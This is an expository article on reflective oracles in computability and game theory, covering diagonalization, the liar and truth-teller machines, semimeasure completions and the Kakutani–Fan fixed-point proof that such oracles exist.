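# Reflective oracles: how agents can model each other without paradox

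## Why programs that predict each other run into contradiction

A reflective oracle is an idealised device in computability theory and game theory that answers questions about what computer programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. Each question is whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. When the true probability is exactly p, the device may answer at random, which avoids paradox. No ordinary computer can do what the device does, but mathematicians can use it in theory to describe agents who reason perfectly about a world that contains other agents of the same power. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined the device and showed that agents who use it to choose their actions play a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution of game theory. Without something like it, the description of such agents is contradictory,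 as a children's game shows.

### Two programs play matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same moment. One player, Even, wins a dollar if the choices match, and the other, Odd, wins it if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues consider two computer programs playing this game with unlimited computing power. Both programs are deterministic, so the same starting point always leads to the same choice. Each has an exact description of the world as it is when deliberation begins, including the other's source code.

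Suppose that each program predicts the other correctly and then plays its best reply. Even is deterministic, so it plays either heads or tails. If Even plays heads, Odd predicts this and plays tails. But Even predicts Odd's tails, and its best reply to tails is tails, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Assuming that Even plays tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. None of the four possible outcomes is consistent with the supposition, because each has a loser that would have chosen the other side if it had predicted correctly.

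Decision theory usually takes as its ideal a perfect Bayesian reasoner, an agent who may be unsure which possible world is the real one but can work out what each available action would lead to in any given world. The two programs here know exactly which world they are in, but they can't work out the consequences of their actions, even with unlimited computing power.

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it, so Even simulates Odd. To predict Even, the simulated Odd starts a simulation of Even, which starts another simulation of Odd. No level ever returns an answer to the level above it, so neither program makes a choice. A program could stop after ten levels and guess. But if its opponent also simulates ten levels, the program has modelled a shallower opponent than the one it faces.

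The loop is harmless in some games. For example, if both players win a dollar when their choices match, and a program that never answers counts as playing tails, then a program that simulates its opponent and copies the result always plays a best reply. Either the simulation finishes and the copy matches, or it runs forever and both programs count as playing tails, which also match. No such convention works for both players in matching pennies. If each player had a program that always found a best reply, the two programs, playing each other, would make a pair of definite choices that neither player would want to change, and matching pennies has no such pair.

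A program can obtain its own source code without being infinitely long, because it can carry part of the text and a recipe for rebuilding the rest. Similarly, the instruction to write a phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks, reproduces itself when the phrase is that instruction. Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 generalizes this trick. Harvey Mudd College's *Recursion Theorem; Other Models of Computation* (2010) states that for any machine R with two inputs there is a machine S such that S(x) = R(x, ⟨S⟩), where ⟨S⟩ is the code of S. The same technique gives two programs access to each other's code.

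### Diagonalization

An old argument from computability theory rules out every general method of prediction, including any that might avoid the loop by analyzing the opponent's code instead of simulating it. The argument concerns Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a program. A Turing machine is a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. The halting problem is to decide, for any such program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop.

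*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) presents the familiar proof. Suppose some procedure solves the halting problem. Then we can write a program q that takes the text of a program p as input and uses the procedure to check whether p would halt when run on its own text. If p would halt, q goes into an infinite loop; if p would not, q halts at once. When q runs on its own text, it halts if and only if it does not halt, so the procedure cannot exist.

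This is diagonalization: building a program that does the opposite of whatever a predictor forecasts for it. The name comes from a picture. List all programs down the side of a table and the same programs, as inputs, along the top, and q differs from every row at the entry on the diagonal. Textbooks usually credit the result to Alan Turing's paper of 1936, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing's machines there run forever by design and that the word "halt" does not occur. The self-referential argument appears in a book by Stephen Kleene from 1952, and Martin Davis supplied the phrase "halting problem" in 1958. (They still think a qualified credit to Turing is fair, since Turing's paper contains nearly all the ingredients.)

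Programs like the halting proof's q, which looks contrived, arise naturally in matching pennies because Odd's payoffs reward doing the opposite of what Even expects. A program that plays Odd by predicting Even's forecast and choosing the best reply is a diagonal program, and Even's forecasts of it must fail for the same reason that the halting procedure does.

### Why a halting oracle does not help

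The contradiction may arise only because Turing machines are too weak. *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (Turing, 1938) introduced a tool for testing this idea: the oracle, an idealised device that answers a fixed kind of question in one step. Turing did not go into its nature, "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine". An oracle machine is an ordinary machine that can also submit a question to the oracle from a special internal state, and its next move depends on the answer.

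A halting oracle solves the halting problem for ordinary Turing machines. A program with this oracle can predict any ordinary program without getting stuck, because it can first check whether the other program halts and run it only if it does. If Even has the oracle and Odd does not, Even can predict Odd perfectly, but Odd cannot in general predict Even. If both have the oracle, neither can use it to check whether the other halts, because the oracle's answers cover only machines that make no oracle calls.

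Turing proved that this gap is unavoidable. The oracle in his 1938 paper is somewhat stronger than a halting oracle. It answers a class of questions that includes whether an ordinary machine will keep printing digits forever. Turing showed that no machine with this oracle can decide, for every machine with the same oracle, whether that machine will keep printing forever. The proof repeats the diagonal argument from his 1936 paper almost word for word. Hamkins and Nenu observe more generally that for each notion of computability, including computability with an oracle, no procedure of that kind solves the halting problem for programs of that kind.

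A more powerful oracle can answer halting questions about machines that use the halting oracle, a still more powerful one can answer them about machines that use *that* oracle, and so on. This hierarchy doesn't help two players who want to predict each other, because each would need a more powerful oracle than the other. In *Topological truth predicates*, Fallenstein (2014) says the usual way around diagonalization is to let an oracle answer questions only about worlds that contain no oracles or strictly weaker ones, which leaves perfect reasoners unable to think about their equals. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) give a single-agent example using Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of predicting a sequence of bits. It considers every program that could be producing the sequence and gives shorter programs more weight.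 Some of those programs loop forever, so the predictor needs a halting oracle to avoid looping with them. But the halting oracle handles only machines without an oracle, so the predictor's hypotheses don't include the predictor itself.

Randomness does not remove the problem. A probabilistic Turing machine can flip coins as it runs, so predicting it means stating the probability of each output. In matching pennies, two such programs could each flip a fair coin, and neither could then do better, but their programmer would have to solve the game beforehand. A program that estimates its opponent's chance of playing heads by running the opponent many times starts the same endless nesting as before. Diagonalization also still produces a contradiction. Suppose a machine obtains a forecast of its own chance of outputting 1, then outputs 1 with certainty if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise.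 A forecast below one half is wrong because the true chance is 1, and any other forecast is wrong because the true chance is 0.

So randomizing the machine is not enough if the forecast stays fixed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about a machine that outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about it. Any deterministic answer produces a paradox, and the oracle is consistent only if it answers by flipping a fair coin.

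### What game theory does instead

The economist Ken Binmore saw this problem almost three decades before anyone proposed a reflective oracle. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) imagined players who are Turing machines and who begin by exchanging their Gödel numbers, which encode their complete designs. A perfectly rational machine should then be able to predict its opponents, because it knows every detail of how they work. A universal Turing machine can do this, since it can run the code of any other machine, but it cannot both predict its opponents perfectly and take part in the game. Binmore concluded that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

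Classical game theory starts from a normal-form game, which consists of a list of players, a finite set of actions for each, and a payoff to every player for each combination of actions. A player may choose a single action (a *pure* strategy) or a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. *Equilibrium points in n-person games by John Nash* (2018) reproduces the opening of the two-page note in which Nash set out these terms. Under mixed strategies, a player's expected payoff is the sum of their payoffs for all combinations of actions, each multiplied by the probability that the players choose that combination. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their own expected payoff by changing only their own strategy.

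Matching pennies has exactly one Nash equilibrium. If Odd plays heads with probability q, Even expects to win q dollars by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. Even is willing to mix only if these amounts are equal, so q = 1/2. The same calculation for Odd shows that Even must also play heads with probability 1/2. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the loser would always switch. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, where the cycle of replies and counter-replies stops, if mixed strategies are allowed.

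For a philosophical defence of that equilibrium, Fallenstein and colleagues cite work by James Joyce and Allan Gibbard on self-ratification, a test of whether an action still looks best to an agent who has taken into account the evidence that they are performing it. Among players who predict each other accurately, flipping a coin passes this test. Playing heads fails because, if Even plays heads, that is evidence that Odd has foreseen it and will play tails, in which case Even should have played tails.

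That is a good reason to call the coin flip stable, but it does not explain how a program would arrive at it. Against an opponent who flips a fair coin, Even earns the same on average from heads, tails or any mixture of the two, and so has no incentive to randomise at exactly one half. The theory assumes that the players are in equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) objects that this assumption does not explain why players who learn from experience should come to play any particular equilibrium. There was also no agreement on which kind of equilibrium to assume. For games in which moves reveal information, Binmore could name at least ten rival notions, each with serious arguments for it.

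Fallenstein and colleagues object, on different grounds, that a normal-form game has to list its players as if they were a separate kind of thing from the world they act in. Real players are physical objects, like rocks and clouds. An agent that meets one should be able to treat it as part of the environment, without being told that it is a player, and work out what it will do from how it operates. Game theory avoids the contradiction between mutually predicting programs partly by never describing the players as programs.

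### Where the idea came from

In November 2014, Fallenstein first proposed keeping the programs and borrowing only the randomness from game theory, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI safety. The post's version of the oracle, stated in set theory, is a function that takes two mutually exclusive sentences and returns a number between 0 and 1. It must return 0 if one of them is true and 1 if the other is, and it may return anything in between if neither is. A further technical condition restricts which pairs of sentences qualify. Fallenstein modelled the proposal on mixed strategies. Game theory had avoided diagonalization by letting players randomise, and Fallenstein let the source of the answers randomise too.

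Paul Christiano liked the model but doubted that many readers would follow it in that form, and suggested a version for computer scientists in a comment under the post. His version used an oracle that takes the description of a coin-flipping program, which may itself call the oracle, and returns the approximate probability that the program outputs 1. Christiano had discussed the idea with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April, after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Fallenstein replied with a simpler version in which the oracle takes a program and a number p, and returns only whether the probability is above or below p.

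The three then wrote the paper together. MIRI announced it in April 2015 in *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, along with the companion paper by Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor on predictors that can include themselves among their hypotheses.

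## What a reflective oracle is

### The definition

A probabilistic oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also flip a coin with any chosen rational probability of heads and query an oracle O. In Fallenstein and colleagues' definition, every query is a pair (M, p), where M is the code of a probabilistic oracle machine and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The query means "Does M output 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle's reply, O(M, p), is 1 for yes and 0 for no. We assume for now that M halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1.

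Write P(M = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1 when M's own queries go to the same oracle O. The oracle is reflective if it meets three conditions for every query:

- If P(M = 1) is greater than p, the answer is 1 with certainty.
- If P(M = 1) is less than p, the answer is 0 with certainty.
- If P(M = 1) equals p, the answer may be 0, 1 or random, with any probabilities.

Suppose M ignores the oracle and outputs 1 with probability 0.7. A reflective oracle then answers 1 to (M, 0.6) and 0 to (M, 0.8), and it may give any answer to (M, 0.7).

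Calls to the oracle are statistically independent, even when they repeat the same query, so a table listing the probability of the answer 1 for each query describes an oracle completely. Suppose a machine makes the same query twice and outputs 1 if the answers agree, and the table's entry for that query is 1/2. With independent calls, the machine outputs 1 half the time. If the oracle instead flipped one coin and kept repeating the result, the machine would always output 1, even though the table would be the same.

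The definition works like an equation with the unknown on both sides, because the table determines how every machine behaves and the machines' behaviour determines which tables are acceptable. This doesn't make it circular, since any given table fixes the output probability of each machine, and we can then compare each entry with the three conditions. A reflective oracle is a table whose entries all meet them. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such a table exists, which the definition alone doesn't guarantee.

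### The liar and the truth-teller

The liar machine L asks the oracle whether L outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer, 1 − O(L, 1/2). Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, L would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, a contradiction. If x were above 1/2, L would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty, also a contradiction. Therefore x = 1/2. L then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which puts the query on the threshold, where the oracle may flip a fair coin. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin flip.

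The oracle sometimes has to randomize with a probability other than 1/2. Suppose a second liar, K, outputs 1 − O(K, 0.3). If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, K outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. This must equal the threshold, 0.3, so x must be 0.7. If x were 0.6, K would output 1 with probability 0.4, which is above the threshold, and the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. If x were 0.8, K would output 1 with probability 0.2, which is below the threshold, and the oracle would have to answer 0 every time. In general, a liar with threshold p forces the oracle to answer 1 with probability 1 − p, so having a deterministic predictor toss a fair coin whenever it meets a paradox would not be enough.

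Some machines query the oracle about themselves without forcing it to randomize. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise outputs 1 − O(M, 1/2). M outputs 1 with probability at least 0.8 whatever the oracle does, so the oracle must answer 1, and M's probability of outputting 1 is then exactly 0.8.

The truth-teller T outputs the oracle's prediction, O(T, 1/2), so T outputs 1 with the same probability x that the oracle answers 1. If the oracle always answers 1, T always outputs 1 and the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is correct for the same reason. A fair coin (x = 1/2) also works, because it puts T exactly on the threshold. No other value of x works. With x = 0.7, for example, T would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time.

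Reflective oracles are therefore not unique, because each of these three choices can be part of a complete table. By the existence theorem in Fallenstein and colleagues' paper, if we fix the answers to some queries in advance, there is an oracle with those answers that meets the conditions on all the other queries. We can fix the answer to (T, 1/2) at any of the three values, and that entry will meet the conditions too, because T makes no other query and so its behaviour depends on that entry alone. The choice also affects other entries. If T outputs 1 half the time, the oracle must answer 0 to (T, 0.7), but if T always outputs 1, the oracle must answer 1.

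### Why randomising at the threshold is enough

A diagonal argument relies on the liar's behaviour jumping between two extremes. With a deterministic oracle, the liar either always outputs 1 or never does, and either answer from the oracle makes the liar do the opposite. With an oracle that can randomise, the liar's chance of outputting 1 falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as x rises from 0 to 1, so it must equal the threshold at some value of x. At the threshold, the oracle may answer with any probability, including that value of x.

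The same reasoning covers any machine M that always halts and makes no query except (M, p). M's chance of outputting 1 varies continuously with x, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. If M's chance is at least p when x = 1, the oracle can always answer 1. If it is at most p when x = 0, the oracle can always answer 0. Otherwise, it is above p when x = 0 and below p when x = 1, so it equals p for some x in between, and the oracle can answer 1 with probability x.

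A program might try to get around this by detecting the randomness. The oracle gives the same answer every time when p differs from the true probability, so two different answers to one query prove that p is exactly right. Suppose D makes the query (D, 1/2) twice, outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then D outputs 1 with probability 1 − x², which equals 1/2 when x is 1/√2, or about 0.71. There is no contradiction in D always outputting 1 when the answers differ, because the probability of 1/2 is an average over all runs, and D outputs 0 on the half of all runs where both answers are 1.

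A test that could always determine whether a machine's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2 would cause a contradiction. A program could apply the test to its own code, output 1 if the result was yes, and flip a fair coin if it was no. If its probability of outputting 1 were 1/2, the test would return yes and the probability would be 1. If the probability were anything else, the test would return no and the probability would be 1/2. So no machine with a reflective oracle can carry out this test.

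The test fails because, when the true probability equals p, the oracle may answer 1 every time, just as it would for a machine whose probability is slightly above p. Queries at nearby thresholds narrow the range, but p and numbers extremely close to it always remain possible. A program can therefore estimate the probability to any precision, but it has no general way to confirm the exact value. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* gives this as the reason the oracle avoids diagonalization.

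### Machines that may never halt

So far every machine in a query has halted with probability 1. This restriction is too narrow for Solomonoff induction because some of its hypotheses loop forever. No deterministic oracle can be right about every program that halts, even if it may return either bit for a program that loops. Fallenstein and colleagues describe such an oracle in slides on Solomonoff induction. It is impossible because the liar halts whichever bit it receives, so the oracle would have to be right about the liar, and it can't be. An oracle that reported which programs loop is also impossible, by the diagonal argument of the halting problem.

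Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*, instead had the oracle treat every machine as if it always produced output, and fill in the missing probabilities. Suppose a machine N outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and runs forever with probability 0.3, so its output probabilities add up to 0.7. Probabilities like these, which may sum to less than one, form a semimeasure. Semimeasures also describe machines that produce long sequences by taking the bits so far as input and outputting the next one. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities at each step. If the machine can run forever without outputting the next bit, the two one-bit extensions of a string can have a lower total probability than the string itself. A query about one of these machines also includes the input, but the conditions are the same for each input, so the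 examples below leave it out.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, gives the current definition for machines with two possible outputs. For each machine M there must be a cutoff q such that

P(M = 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(M = 0).

The oracle answers 1 whenever p is below q and 0 whenever p is above q, and it may randomise when p equals q. For N, the cutoff can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. If a machine is certain to halt, the two bounds are equal, so q is P(M = 1) and the definition reduces to the original one.

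The cutoff q turns the semimeasure into a full probability distribution, called its completion, in which 1 has probability q and 0 has probability 1 − q. If N's cutoff is 0.6, the completion assigns 0.1 of the missing 0.3 to 1 and the other 0.2 to 0. Completion never lowers the probability of an output, but the division of the missing probability is otherwise arbitrary, which is another reason reflective oracles are not unique. For example, a machine that always loops can have any cutoff from 0 to 1. Two machines with identical output probabilities can have different completions under the same oracle, because the oracle assigns a cutoff to each program separately.

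A program with the oracle can find q by binary search. It asks about the midpoint of the range in which q must lie, keeps the upper half if the answer is 1 and the lower half if it is 0, and repeats. If N's cutoff is 0.6, the search begins like this:

| Query | Answer | Range that contains q |
|---|---|---|
| (N, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| (N, 0.75) | 0 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| (N, 0.625) | 0 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
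| (N, 0.5625) | 1 | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

After 20 queries the range is less than one millionth wide. If a midpoint equals q, the answer may be random, but either answer works because q is an endpoint of both halves. The search uses N's code only to write the queries and never runs N, so it can't get stuck when N does. This also avoids the endless nesting that arises when two programs simulate each other.

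In the same slides, Fallenstein and colleagues use this search to replace a machine that may loop with one that halts with probability 1. At each stage the new machine flips a fair coin. On heads it outputs the oracle's answer to the current query and stops. On tails it makes the query again, moves to the next midpoint as in the search, and starts another stage. If the cutoff is 0.6, the answers at successive stages are the binary digits of 0.6 (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …). The machine stops at the first stage with probability 1/2, at the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so its chance of outputting 1 is 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 0.6. It samples from N's completion and needs two stages on average.

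### The looser definition of 2016

Leike and colleagues require their oracle to answer 1 if P(M = 1) is greater than p, and 0 if P(M = 0) is greater than 1 − p. For N, these rules fix the answer to every query with p below 0.5 or above 0.8. Between those values, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability, and that probability can be different for each p, so there need not be a single cutoff. For example, the oracle could always answer 0 to (N, 0.6) and 1 to (N, 0.7), as if N's chance of outputting 1 were at most 0.6 and also at least 0.7.

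Under this definition, binary search can converge to a different number each time. Suppose a machine always loops and the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.9 to every query about it. Each step of the search then goes up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1. Leike and colleagues define the completed probability as the average of the limit, which is 0.9 here. Since the limit always lies between the two bounds, its average does too, and completion still never lowers the probability of an output.

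*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* calls an oracle with a single cutoff a "step reflective oracle". Its answers drop from 1 to 0 in one step as p increases. Every step oracle satisfies the looser rules, but some oracles that satisfy the looser rules are not step oracles. The two definitions agree about machines that are certain to halt, because the two bounds are then equal. The looser definition slightly simplifies the proof that some reflective oracle is limit computable, while the step definition needs no averaging to complete a machine.

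*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* attributes the step definition to the 2015 paper by Fallenstein and colleagues, but that paper gives the loose pair of conditions for machines that may not halt. The single cutoff appears only in its existence proof, which constructs an oracle that has one.

### More than two outputs

With two outputs, the oracle needs to answer questions only about output 1, because output 0 gets the remaining probability. Rock-paper-scissors has three actions, so a query must also name the action it is about. But if a machine always loops, the loose rules place no limit on the answers about any of its actions. The oracle could then imply that the machine plays rock, paper and scissors with probability 0.9 each, which is not a probability distribution.

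The step definition extends more easily. Each action has its own cutoff, no cutoff may be lower than the machine's probability of playing that action, and the cutoffs must add up to 1. Suppose a machine plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.2 and scissors with 0.1, and loops with probability 0.2. Cutoffs of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 would be acceptable. The definition doesn't need to state an upper bound for each action, because it follows from the lower bounds on the other two and the fixed total.

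Another option is to write the actions in binary and keep the two-output oracle. *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* explains how to handle long outputs by asking the oracle only about the next bit, given the bits so far. For example, rock could be 0, paper 10 and scissors 11. If the first bit is 1 with probability 0.4, and the second is then 1 with probability 0.25, the machine plays rock with probability 0.6, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.1. Leike and colleagues implicitly rely on such codes. This causes no serious difficulty, but a full statement of their algorithms would have to describe them bit by bit.

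Players may also have different actions. Suppose one player chooses heads or tails and another chooses rock, paper or scissors. If the cutoffs for all five actions added up to 1 and the coin player's program looped forever, the oracle could give that player some probability of playing rock, which is not one of its moves. Giving each player a separate oracle would not solve this, because each player's program may ask about the other's, and the oracles would have to answer consistently about each other.

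*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* solves the problem by giving each symbol a type. Heads and tails belong to one type, and rock, paper and scissors to another. Everyone uses the same oracle, but the cutoffs add up to 1 within each type. The symbol in a query determines the type, and the oracle treats any output of another type as if the machine had failed to halt. For example, suppose a machine outputs heads with probability 0.6 and rock with probability 0.3, and loops with probability 0.1. For questions about heads and tails, the oracle divides the remaining 0.4 between them, so the cutoff for heads can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. The same method works when one type contains a player's actions and the other contains its observations, so one oracle can complete both the player's program and the program for its surroundings.

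## Why a consistent oracle always exists

The liar machine L has a consistent answer because we can adjust the probability that the oracle answers 1 until L's behaviour is exactly at the threshold. A full oracle has infinitely many such probabilities, and changing one to fix the answer about one machine can make the answers about others wrong. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some choice of probabilities makes all the answers consistent at once. Their proof extends a picture we can draw for L.

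### The liar on a graph

Let x again be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (L, 1/2). Each x determines how L behaves, which in turn determines which answer probabilities are correct. As before, the only correct probability is 1 if x is below 1/2, and 0 if x is above 1/2.

We can plot x along the bottom of a square and the correct answer probability up the side. The graph runs along the top edge until x = 1/2 and along the bottom edge after that. In a consistent oracle, the actual answer probability is also a correct one, so we need a point where the graph meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. But at x = 1/2 the graph jumps from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

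But at x = 1/2, L is on the threshold and every answer probability is correct, so the graph includes the whole vertical line joining the two pieces. The diagonal crosses this line at height 1/2, which represents a fair coin flip. For the truth-teller T, the graph runs along the bottom, rises at x = 1/2 and continues along the top. It meets the diagonal at T's three consistent answers, 0, 1/2 and 1.

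A single graph is not enough when machines query the oracle about each other. Suppose A outputs the oracle's answer to (B, 1/2), and B outputs the opposite of its answer to (A, 1/2). If the oracle answers 1 to (B, 1/2) with probability 0.6, A outputs 1 with probability 0.6, so the answer to (A, 1/2) must always be 1. Then B always outputs 0, so the answer to (B, 1/2) must always be 0. But then A also always outputs 0, and the answer about A is wrong. Correcting the two answers in turn never ends, although they are consistent if both are fair coin flips. The general proof therefore has to solve for all the answers at once.

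### Candidates and their revisions

The proof works with candidates, each a complete guess in two parts, which Fallenstein and colleagues call *query* and *eval*. For each query (M, p), the number query(M, p) is a guess at the probability that the oracle answers 1. For each machine M, the number eval(M) is a guess at the probability that M outputs 1. The two parts need not agree.

A set of rules then turns each candidate into one or more revised candidates. The rules for the oracle's answers are the three conditions in the definition, with eval(M) in place of the true probability. The revised query(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) is greater than p, 0 if eval(M) is less than p, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.

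The rules for eval look only one step ahead. Fallenstein and colleagues treat the contents of a machine's tapes as part of the machine, so M becomes a new machine after each step of its computation, and that machine has its own entry in eval. The revised eval(M) depends on what M does first:

| First step of M | Revised eval(M) |
|---|---|
| An ordinary step that leads to N | eval(N) |
| A coin flip that leads to N with probability r and otherwise to N′ | r × eval(N) + (1 − r) × eval(N′) |
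| Halting | 1 if the output is 1, 0 if it is 0, any number from 0 to 1 if it is something else |
| An oracle call on (M′, p) that leads to N if the answer is 1 and to N′ if it is 0 | q × eval(N) + (1 − q) × eval(N′), where q = query(M′, p) |

For the liar, if we ignore the steps in which L writes down its own code and assume that eval is already correct for machines that are about to halt, the revised eval(L) is 1 − query(L, 1/2). If a candidate has query(L, 1/2) = 0.9 and eval(L) = 0.4, the rules change these numbers to 0 and 0.1, respectively. If both numbers are 1/2, the revised eval(L) is again 1/2, and the revised query(L, 1/2) may be anything, including 1/2. A candidate that is one of its own revisions is a *fixed point*, like the crossing point on the graph.

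### From a fixed point to an oracle

Given a fixed point, let the oracle answer each query with the probabilities that `query` specifies. These answers agree with `eval`, so we only need to show that `eval` correctly describes what the machines do when they use this oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues show this by induction on the number of steps. They claim that, for any number of steps t, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within t steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within t steps. For t = 0 this says only that eval(M) lies between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, eval(M) is the average of the values for the machines that M may turn into after one step, weighted by their probabilities. If the claim holds for those machines over t steps, it holds for M over t + 1. Letting t grow without limit gives

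P(M = 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M = 0).

If M is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the two bounds are equal and eval(M) is exactly the probability that M outputs 1. Otherwise, eval(M) is the cutoff in the step definition. The machine from the earlier example outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and loops with probability 0.3. Each step of the loop leads to another looping machine, and the rules require only that all of these have the same value, c. The original machine's value is therefore 0.5 + 0.3c, which can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8.

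Without eval, we would have to calculate each machine's output probability from query, and this probability can jump. Suppose J repeats one query until the answer is 1, and then outputs 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.001, J is certain to output 1 eventually, but if that probability is 0, J never outputs anything. The one-step rules avoid the jump because at a fixed point they require eval(J) = q + (1 − q) × eval(J), where q is the probability of the answer 1. So eval(J) must be 1 when q is positive, but can have any value, including 1, when q is 0.

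### Kakutani's theorem

Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem guarantees a fixed point for rules of this kind in finitely many dimensions. Candidates have infinitely many entries, so Fallenstein and colleagues use Ky Fan's 1952 extension of the theorem. Glicksberg (1952) proved essentially the same result in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*. Fan's theorem has conditions on the space of candidates, the set of revisions of each candidate, and how that set changes from one candidate to the next.

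The space must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate. A quarter turn of a disc leaves its centre in place, but a quarter turn of the rim alone, which isn't convex, moves every point. The space must also be compact, meaning that every sequence of candidates has a subsequence that converges to a candidate. The number line isn't compact, and adding 1 moves every point on it.

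A candidate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, so an average of two candidates is also a candidate. The set of candidates is compact, meaning that every sequence of candidates has a subsequence that converges to a candidate, where a sequence converges if each entry does. The machines and rational thresholds are countable, so we can number the entries 1, 2, 3 and so on. From any sequence of candidates, we can pick a subsequence in which entry 1 converges, then a subsequence of that in which entry 2 also converges, and continue. The first member of the first subsequence, the second member of the second, and so on form a subsequence of the original in which every entry converges.

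The set of revisions of each candidate must be non-empty and convex. The rules apply to each entry separately, and either fix it at one number or let it range from 0 to 1. The revisions therefore form a box with zero length along each fixed entry. The box is non-empty, and it is convex because it contains every average of its points.

The last condition is a closed graph. If a sequence of candidates converges, and a sequence of permitted revisions, one for each candidate, also converges, then the limit of the revisions must be a permitted revision of the limit of the candidates. The rules for eval meet this condition because they use only sums and products of a few entries, which carry over to the limit. For query(M, p), suppose the limit of eval(M) is greater than p. Then eval(M) is greater than p from some point in the sequence onwards, so the revised answer is 1 from there on and its limit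 is 1, as the rule requires. The same argument works if the limit of eval(M) is less than p. If it equals p, the rule permits any answer.

All the conditions hold, so a fixed point exists, and with it a reflective oracle.

Glicksberg derives the infinite-dimensional theorem from Kakutani's original. Because the set of candidates is compact, for any margin of error there is a finite list that has a member within that margin of every candidate. The weighted averages of the listed candidates form a finite-dimensional set. Glicksberg also counts any candidate within the margin of a revision as a revision, so every candidate in this set has a revision in the set. Kakutani's theorem then gives a candidate that is within the margin of one of its own original revisions. As the margin shrinks to zero, compactness ensures that these near-solutions cluster around some candidate, which is an exact fixed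 point because the graph is closed.

### Where a deterministic oracle fails

If the oracle had to answer deterministically, every entry of query would be 0 or 1. The space of candidates would then not be convex, because the average of 0 and 1 is 1/2, which is not an allowed entry.

Suppose we kept the original space and changed only the rule for eval(M) = p. If the rule permitted only the answers 0 and 1, the set of revisions would not be convex. If it permitted only 1, the graph would not be closed, because values of eval(M) slightly below p give the answer 0. The revised answers would then converge to 0 as eval(M) rises to p, but the rule would forbid 0 at p itself. Approaching p from above shows in the same way that the rule must permit 1. A closed graph therefore requires both 0 and 1 at the threshold, and convexity requires every answer between them, which is the freedom that the definition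 gives the oracle. No other theorem could remove the need for this freedom, because the liar has no correct deterministic answer.

### Fixing some answers in advance

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for any oracle, reflective or not, and any set R of queries, there is an oracle that is reflective on every query in R and keeps the original answer probabilities on every other query. The basic existence theorem is the special case where R contains all queries. The proof needs only one new rule, which sets the revised entry for each query outside R to its original value. Because that value is constant, it trivially satisfies the conditions on revisions.

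The answers we keep may be wrong. If we fix the answer to (L, 1/2) at 1, L always outputs 0, so the answer is false. The theorem still gives an oracle that is right on every other query. For example, it answers 0 to (L, 0.4) and correctly predicts machines that use the false answer.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* describes a case in which the fixed answers are sure to stay correct. If the machines in a group query the oracle only about members of the group, the oracle's answers about other machines cannot affect how the group behaves. We can therefore fix answers that are correct for the group, and the completed oracle will be reflective on all queries. The paper compares this to extending a set of linearly independent vectors to a basis.

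The group can consist of one machine that loops forever on every input. Its cutoffs are unrestricted, so for each string of bits we can set the cutoff to any probability we choose for the next bit being 1. This means that for every probability distribution over infinite bit sequences, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle lets a program sample from it. We could also set the machine's cutoff on input n to 1 if the nth ordinary program halts and to 0 if it doesn't, so some reflective oracles contain the answers to the halting problem for ordinary programs. No single oracle works for every distribution, because there are more distributions than programs.

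### Larger alphabets

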